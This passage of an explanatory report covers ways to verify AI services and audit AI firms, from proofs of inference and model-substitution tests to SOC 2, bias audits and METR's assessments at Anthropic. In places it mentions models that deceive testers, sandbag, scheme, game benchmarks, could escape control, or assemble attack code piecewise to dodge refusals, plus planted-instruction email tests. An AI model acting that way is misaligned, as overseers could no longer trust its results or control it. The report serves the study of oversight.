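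These proofs are slow to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an earlier system, zkLLM, on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and one proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. At that rate, proving the answers to 500 test questions would take more than two days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 16 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, counting only the operations its method covers. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layer and keeps each part below 4 kilobytes, but its tests used small layers, and the model's attention component takes longer to prove as layers grow.

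*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster protocol. The developer puts all the model's intermediate values into a hash tree and opens only those along a path through the network. Committing to the values takes 6 milliseconds and checking takes 12. But the customer checks only the opened values, and the proof reveals the weights that go with them.

All these methods need the provider's cooperation. Without it, a customer can only compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such comparisons could detect a provider secretly substituting a cheaper model. Classifiers did no better than guessing at telling a model's text from that of a compressed copy. A statistical comparison of answers became useless when the provider used the compressed copy for only a fifth of requests. Benchmarks hardly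 helped, since one large model scored 78.2% and its compressed copy 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send them to the real model. Log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word, gave a much stronger signal, but few providers disclosed them in full.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe a cheaper and more sensitive test. It asks for a choice from a short list of, for example, letters, numbers or colours. Models favour certain options, and these preferences differ from model to model. The auditor asks a suspect service five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted service. For each question *j*, this gives a p-value *p*ⱼ, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two services behave identically.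 The test combines the five values as

*T* = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − *p*ⱼ)]

and converts *T* back into a single p-value. One very small value dominates the sum. If four questions give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.0001, the combined p-value is about 0.0005, so four uninformative questions don't hide a revealing one.

The researchers tried 240 pairs of claimed and actual models, drawn from 16 current ones. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, the test was right in over 99.5% of audits, which cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents each. They didn't pair any model with a compressed copy of itself, the case where earlier tests had failed.

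The test often raises an alarm when the service is running the expected model with changed settings. For GPT-6 Sol, adding a neutral persona or a long irrelevant text triggered it every time. These are false alarms when checking for a substituted model, but they could help detect drift. The test cannot distinguish a substituted model from a hidden instruction or an added tool. A service that recognises the five questions can also send them to the expected model, a problem Miao and colleagues leave open.

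Brundage and colleagues include statistical signatures of this kind in audits with moderate assurance, and require hardware attestation only at their highest level.

| Method | What it establishes | Whom to trust | Cost | Scale now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-guardrail | A public guardrail program handled this response | The platform's operator and any outside model provider | 25–38% more delay, 18.5 times the hourly price | Agents that call large outside models |
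| Attestable audit | The model that answers received this test score | The platform's operator | 48 times the GPU price per token in the prototype; protection on new GPUs costs 1–3% of throughput | 8 billion parameters in the prototype, 229 billion for protected GPUs |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this output | The mathematics and the software that checks it | Seconds to minutes per proof | Up to 13 billion parameters, for some operations |
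| Statistical test | The service answers like a reference service | Whoever runs the reference service | Under 5 cents per audit | Any model with a trusted reference |

### Routes around a valid attestation

Suppose the shop runs its refund assistant in an enclave, but an old script on another computer uses the same payment key to issue refunds of any size. Every attestation is valid, even though the script bypasses the 200-euro rule. The payment service could block the script by accepting only refund requests signed with a key from the enclave. In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, an enclave creates a key pair when it starts and attests the public key. The shop's enclave could create its signing key the same way. Employees who issue refunds by hand would then need a separate account, which the disclosure record should list.

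The shop also rents its model, which runs on the developer's computers. The enclave can prove that it contacted the developer's genuine address and what it sent there, but not which model replied. Jin and colleagues let whoever checks the proof decide whether to trust the developer. Not knowing which model replied hardly matters for the refund limit, which ordinary code enforces, but it matters a great deal for a claim that the assistant treats customers alike. Until the developer attests its own servers, the only evidence the shop can offer is the developer's word and a statistical test.

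A later change to the privileges is harder to detect. On 3 December, an employee widens the mailbox token from the refunds folder to the whole mailbox. The email provider stores the token's scopes, so nothing in the enclave changes and the measurement still matches. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) similarly notes that an attested agent "can still silently acquire tools", and proposes tying each agent's tools to a certificate. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the model, tools and instructions with approved versions before each run, but so far only in a simulation. It doesn't repeat the check for other agents the request reaches later.

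Neither check would catch the wider token, because the tool's code stays the same. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that verified hardware is not enough and calls for "capability attestation", which would also cover what an agent can do. At the start of each run, the attested program could fetch the mailbox token's current scopes from the email provider and include them in its commitment. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions stay within the limits of its job. That could reveal the first search outside the refunds folder, but not the excess permission before the agent uses it.

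### What the shop could prove today

Suppose the shop puts the loop software, instructions, filter and refund rule into one measured program, and gives auditors the files behind the measurement. It could then prove these parts of its disclosure record:

| Item in the record | What attestation could prove today | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The exact instructions and loop software | The model, unless its developer attests it |
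| Tools | Every tool that the program can call | Other programs that hold the same credentials |
| Large transfers | Version 4 of the rule checked each call from this program | That the payment service accepts no other route |
| Filters | Version 12 of the email filter ran with a threshold of 0.7 | How many attacks it misses |
| Mailbox, order and payment access | Which requests the program sent | What each credential allows, according to the service that issued it |
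| Combined access | Nothing | The graph of rights |
| Starting and continuing | The limit of 10 steps per email | That every email reached the program |
| Work without a person | The program had a signed approval before each large payment | Whether the employee looked at the request |
| Changes | The program contains no function for editing its own rules | Changes to accounts elsewhere |
| Stopping | Nothing | Timed tests |
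| Logs | The program produced these entries | That the shop keeps them for a year |
| Validity | The running program matches the published measurement | That nobody has changed a credential since the last check |

Even the entry on large transfers depends on data from outside the enclave. The rule uses the total already refunded on each order, and the enclave loses its data when it shuts down. If the program reads that total from the shop's database, someone at the shop can reset it to zero, and the attested code will approve another 180 euros. The program should get the total from the payment service instead.

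Attestation may be more work than it is worth for a single small shop. An auditor can already check the 200-euro limit against the payment service's list of refunds, and can find out on a surprise visit whether the filter's settings have changed. The firm that built the assistant has a better reason to set up attestation, because it could prepare one measured program and let every shop that buys it check the same hash.

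## Audits of AI products and of the firms that use them

A shop that asks the builder of its refund assistant for independent evidence is more likely to receive a report or a certificate than an attested program. The usual report is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a company's internal controls. A certificate may be for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, or AIUC-1, a newer standard for agents. New York City law requires employers to commission bias audits of certain hiring software, and the EU's AI Act will require a conformity assessment, which checks a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before it goes on sale.

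| | SOC 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AIUC-1 certificate | New York bias audit | EU conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Up to five categories; only security is compulsory | Requirements for managing AI across an organisation | Requirements for agents in six areas | A formula for comparing groups of applicants, with no pass mark | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
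| Evidence | The company's description and samples of its records | Policies, risk assessments, interviews and records | Documents, settings and attacks on the agent | Results for past applicants, or test data | Technical documentation and test results |
| Who examines it | An accounting firm | A certification body | An approved audit firm | An independent auditor | Usually the provider itself |
| Who pays | The company | The company | The company | The employer or the software's vendor | The provider |
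| What is public | Usually nothing; customers can request the report in confidence | The certificate and its scope | The certificate | A summary of the results | For most listed uses, an entry in an EU database |
| Guardrails | Those the company lists as controls | The process for choosing them | Yes, with tests | No | Yes |
| Access privileges | Those of accounts within the described system | The process for managing them | Yes | No | Partly, under cybersecurity |
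| Autonomous functions | Only if a listed control covers them | The process for assessing their risks | Partly, through limits on tool calls | No | Partly, under human oversight |

Auditors have a conflict of interest because the firm they audit pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of the most advanced AI companies disclose their financial ties, and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for other ways of paying auditors. The same conflict exists when a small software firm hires an auditor.

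### What a SOC 2 report covers

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the SOC 2 criteria. The five categories are security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. An examination goes roughly like this:

1. The company describes the system that the report will cover and chooses any categories beyond security.
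2. It lists the controls that, in its view, satisfy the criteria.
3. The auditor tests these controls, often on samples of records. A Type 1 report covers their design on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six or twelve months.
4. The auditor gives an opinion and, in a Type 2 report, lists the tests and any exceptions.

The company writes its own controls to meet fixed criteria. The access criteria, for instance, call for attention to least privilege. The firm that built the refund assistant might respond with the control "a manager reviews all employee accounts every quarter". The auditor would ask for the year's four reviews and check that a manager carried out each one. All four could be in order even if the assistant's token gives access to the whole mailbox, because the reviews cover only employee accounts and the token does not belong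 to an employee.

A report with a clean opinion, often called a pass, is of some use to someone buying an agent. It can support the claim that the builder removes former employees' access and reviews code changes before release, which makes it harder for one programmer to delete the 200-euro check. It doesn't include a figure for how many attack emails the filter misses, because the criteria don't require one.

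The audit also covers only the system described in the report. Reports commonly leave out the controls of suppliers, such as the model's developer, and list tasks that customers must do themselves, such as deciding which employees may approve refunds. A buyer should first check that the description includes the agent, and then look for the 200-euro rule among the controls.

### The allegations against Delve

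A clean audit report is worth little if nobody tested the controls. In early 2026, in *Delve*, an anonymous author called DeepDelver accused the startup Delve, which sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and similar audits, of producing the appearance of compliance for its customers. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the central allegations, which are that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended and that reports marked controls as effective despite missing evidence of access reviews, logging or incident response tests. If the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may hold unreliable reports.

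Delve denies the claims. It says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. According to the business blog Development Corporate, the audit firm Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve.

WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, whose title presents the allegations as fact, describes 493 of 494 leaked reports as nearly identical. Similar wording alone proves little, because auditors reuse standard text and customers of the same software may well adopt the same controls. An audit conclusion written before the end of the period it covers would be much harder to explain innocently.

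Delve has left the startup programme Y Combinator, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, and WeMoral mentions a class action. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver considers the allegations specific enough to take seriously but has not verified them. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on them.

A buyer can make some easy checks of its own. It can contact the audit firm to confirm that the report is genuine, and compare the date of the opinion with the end of the period the report covers. It can also ask to see the evidence behind one control, such as last quarter's access review.

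### Standards written for AI

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. The standard covers the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage AI. The organisation assesses its risks and the effects of its AI systems on people. It then reviews an annex of 38 controls and records which it has adopted and why it has left out the rest. A certification body reviews the documents, then uses interviews and records to check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

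This process can't establish that the refund limit works or that it is low enough. If the builder assesses the risk of refund fraud, accepts a limit of 5,000 euros, names someone responsible and reviews the decision every year, an auditor might question the builder's reasoning, but the standard sets no limit of its own.

AIUC-1 deals more directly with what a particular agent can do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also offers insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Its requirements include limits on an agent's access, safeguards against unsafe tool calls, and regular tests by outside specialists. For the refund assistant, a specialist could send emails with planted instructions and see whether any money leaves the account.

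Such a test covers only the configuration that the builder submits, not tools that a shop adds later, such as a gift-card tool. The company behind the standard also has mixed incentives, because an insurer that pays for agents' mistakes wants the tests to find faults but can sell more policies if more agents pass.

Official guidance on agents is also becoming specific enough for auditors to use. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before launch, define when a person must approve its actions (particularly high-stakes or irreversible ones), and check whether human oversight remains effective.

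An auditor could turn the advice on approvals into a test by listing everything the refund assistant does that nobody can undo. Replies to customers would be on that list, and the assistant sends them without approval. The shop would then have to add an approval step or explain why it doesn't need one.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places the duty of conformity assessment on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Whether an outsider takes part depends on the type of system:

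| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses that the Act lists | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it applies the EU's official technical standards in full; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in safety functions of regulated products, such as lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, which may be an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

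The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, introduced these dates, the National Law Review reported that month. Without the amendments, the duties for listed uses would have started on 2 August 2026. If a supplier advertises a completed assessment under the Act before the new dates, it did the assessment voluntarily.

In a self-assessment, the provider compares its quality management, technical documentation and development process with the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. Some requirements concern guardrails and autonomy. For example, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard its output and stop it, and the provider must protect the system against manipulated inputs. Authorities can demand the documentation later, but no outsider has to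 read it before the system goes on sale.

If the shop used the refund assistant for a high-risk purpose such as credit checks, the shop could itself become the provider, because it would have changed the system's purpose. It would then have to assess software that another firm built, and would need that firm's documentation to do it.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires an independent audit of hiring software. The EU's rules allow providers to assess such software themselves. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must obtain a bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

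In a bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the law sets no minimum. It also does not require the audit to cover guardrails or access privileges, so a complete audit could omit that a hiring tool has access to every employee's mailbox.

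The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights it above every other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit, and applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives the score.

This made the law's early effect hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may have used no such tool or decided that theirs was outside the rules. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

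Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8. Employers may have withheld worse results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study had clients who paid to have a covered tool audited and then declined to publish the audit.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, which is compatible with the earlier count because one audit contains many ratios. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of results for real applicants. Some of these data came from a random number generator, so they cannot show how a tool treats people.

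Missing data was a more common problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advance, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belong to this group, its selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

For example, if 45 of 100 women and half of the men advance, the ratio is 0.9. If another 40 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the true ratio could be from 0.64 to 1.21, depending on how many of them advanced. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published ratios and found that 70% could be below 0.8. They recognise that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as known ones, the share fell to 28%.

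The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting Group, a seller of bias audits, describe the method in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The state's auditors interviewed officials, studied procedures and made test calls to the city's 311 complaint line. They also re-examined 32 companies whose published audits the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had already reviewed.

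The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality and independence of the companies' audits, the data and methods, and public posting. 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

All 32 companies had published an audit, so these problems occurred at employers that had at least tried to comply. The comparison did not include employers that had published none.

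The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the department relied mainly on complaints and most of the test complaints were misdirected. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

A lack of money and expertise explains part of this record. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the then commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap when the law passed. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, now has a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, and is paying attention to algorithmic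 decisions.

Connecticut has since chosen a less demanding requirement. Cunningham and Witt explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) that from October 2027 employers there must give applicants and employees a notice stating the tool's name, purpose and data sources, but do not have to commission a bias audit. An employer that tests for bias anyway may be able to use the results to defend against a discrimination claim.

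## Audits of frontier AI developers

An auditor can test the shop's refund limit without examining the model behind it. An audit of the company that trained the model would address whether the model would hide its abilities during a test or help someone plan a cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues call such a company a frontier developer if its general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best in the world. Outsiders have examined several of these companies, mostly by invitation and on terms that the companies could influence.

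### Who examines the developers

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests what AI agents can do on their own and reviews the risk reports that developers write about themselves. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for their governments. According to Brundage and colleagues, these two bodies found safety problems before release, and developers then fixed them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems.

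At the end of 2025, most evaluators still had the same access as an ordinary customer. They worked under confidential contracts, and some developers' system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them. A typical assessment covered a model at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without inviting evaluators to test them again. Evaluators also depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

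Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most audits, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the industry's pace. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones, much as they do in finance. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain from such a system. Other industries already divide the work this way, though, and the paper also cites failures of this approach, including the audits of Enron and Wirecard.

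### Why outputs alone are not enough

With black-box access, an auditor sends text to a model and reads what comes back. In 2024, Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and others argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this leaves too much hidden. Suppose an auditor asks for help attacking a hospital's network and gets a refusal. She can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. The difference matters because someone who stole the model could run it without the filter. If the developer lets her switch the filter off, she can test the two separately.

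White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity as it runs. An auditor can use these to calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and pursue the most promising changes instead of guessing. She can also briefly train the model further. If a model that seemed to know little about a subject then answers at an expert level, it probably had most of the knowledge already. Gray-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives her some of the internals.

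Casper, Ezell and others also argued for "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results. A high benchmark score is nearly worthless if the training data contained the answers, which an auditor might discover by searching the data but could not establish from the score alone.

Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to become more important. Companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally and withhold details of their safeguards that could help attackers. More capable models may also get better at deceiving testers or deliberately performing badly.

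If auditors have deep access, someone could steal the model's weights through them, and an auditor with several clients could carry one company's secrets to another. Brundage and colleagues propose a practice from company mergers, in which a small team reads confidential files in an isolated "clean room" and takes no part in decisions that could use them. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops. The developer should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare its next model for them.

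Secure enclaves could in principle protect both sides. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tested it with Anthropic and the UK institute on protected Nvidia chips, but only on small systems not in production. Until this works at full scale, auditors need a way to respond when a company declines a request. Brundage and colleagues recommend that they count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

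### Who decides what the public reads

METR's agreements with developers have changed considerably since 2025. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato of METR said that none of the omitted material affected the conclusions.

Later that year, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other internal material, so METR could compare what Anthropic knew with what it planned to publish. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer that tried to game the review.

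METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could cause harm on purpose. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide what non-public evidence went into the public report but had no editorial control over it.

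Terms were stricter for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered the August 2026 risk report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication, and did neither. The veto is still a problem for readers, because they wouldn't hear about a review that Anthropic blocked.

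In October, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) described a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they were worried about trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). The company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

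According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the team has six members, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, and METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

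Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The daily work may well be similar, but bank examiners have legal authority and banks can't make them leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for this itself and considers pooled or government funding a better solution.

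### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs some way to tell three weeks of sending prompts from three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
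| Access | Several versions of one system, with chains of thought and filters that the auditor can switch off; a few internal documents | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, safety documents, interviews | All models in full, training data, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several independent teams |
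| Taken on trust | Most of what the company states | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has an entirely new way to cheat |
| Possible conclusion | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with novel cyberattacks | The company's own test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release rules | No secret training run exceeded an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them |
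| What it can miss | Hidden abilities, undisclosed systems, practice that differs from the documents | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, skilled fraud | Compromised hardware or monitoring, collusion | Unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography |
| Rough cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Feasible, as judged in January 2026 | Already | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Perhaps early 2027, if large investments began soon | Perhaps late 2027, on the same condition |

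The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. At the two lower levels, an auditor looks for mistakes and carelessness, and a company that set out to fool her would probably succeed. At AAL-3 she should catch most concealment, partly through compute accounting, which tracks what a company does with its computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy for 90 days. Together they perform

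100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

If the records account for 95% of this computation, an undisclosed training run during that period can have used at most the remaining 5%, about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is still enough to train a capable model, so the records must account for nearly all of the computation. The auditor must also know that the company has no other chips, and AAL-3 can't fully rule out hidden chips at a company determined to cheat.

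Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They concede that some other industries would not call an AAL-1 examination an audit. They also call their cost figures highly uncertain, and their dates are forecasts. The process lets a company fix the problems an auditor finds before the report is published, so a favourable report may describe the company only after those fixes. This is good for safety, but readers learn little about how the company behaves when nobody is checking.

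At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must fund the auditor. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its recent work, but Accenture's contract would not meet this requirement.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that much of the scrutiny of frontier AI developers can be called auditing yet. She points out that companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught a model to game them. She thinks safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

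Her objection is strong for claims like "this model will not seize control", but weaker for claims like "we completed these six tests before release", which an auditor with the right records can check today. An assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditor investigated, and even a thorough investigation can't verify a claim that nobody knows how to test.

### When a correct finding misleads

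An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still give readers a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds, including configuration drift.

Portfolio blindness is the mistake of auditing a company's most visible system and overlooking the rest. A developer also has research models, previews for partners, versions adapted to particular customers, and internal tools that often hold broader permissions than the public product. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which even a flawless audit of ChatGPT in June would not have covered.

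A system can also be unsafe even when each part is safe on its own. A model may refuse to write a complete attack program but write each piece in a separate conversation, where it looks harmless. An agent's software may then combine the pieces. Conversely, a model with worrying tendencies sometimes does little harm because the software around it limits what it can do.

The last error concerns security boundaries. An auditor who tests only a developer's public service would miss poor defenses on the computers that store the model's weights. The public service might have careful logins, rate limits and misuse monitoring, but an intruder who copies the weights can run the model without any of these safeguards. Brundage and colleagues cite at least two frontier companies from which people have stolen AI research secrets.

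To avoid such errors, they want lead auditors to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, including who may approve a release and whether staff cut corners. A list of every internal agent and its credentials would be the useful starting point for auditing a developer's access privileges. The list may be long, and these agents may matter more than the product customers see.

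### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports discuss how much AI speeds up the company's own research. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found problems with the survey's sample size, question wording and presentation of the topic.

METR then investigated the matter itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic paid nothing but supplied free model usage, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*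 (2026) reports that METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor was given the chance to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

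Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration is the score's yearly rise since October 2025 divided by its yearly rise before then. METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

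The earlier rate matters as much as the recent one. Brinsa mentions a relatively slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025, which may make the later rise look larger. If the earlier rate, *s*₁, should be a fifth higher, an estimate of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, according to Bot Mutiny, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

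METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

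METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the assessment. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, it had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

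Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR as writing that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since describing how to do AI research faster would help its competitors. But a table of what METR can't show is little help to readers who distrust METR or want to know whether 1.3 or 3 is closer to the truth.

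METR's inside access was useful on a smaller matter. Anthropic's public risk report in August had described AI as speeding up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, though a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

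METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, and found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording may have been literally accurate, and no test of the public models could have shown how close the figure was. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

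This assessment does not fit neatly into one assurance level. Its length, interviews and internal records resemble AAL-2, but METR had no hands-on access to the unreleased models and studied only the speed of research. METR could give an informed opinion on that question, but the opinion provides no assurance about Anthropic's safeguards, because METR did not examine whether the company's guardrails work or what its internal agents can access.

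### The dismissals at OpenAI

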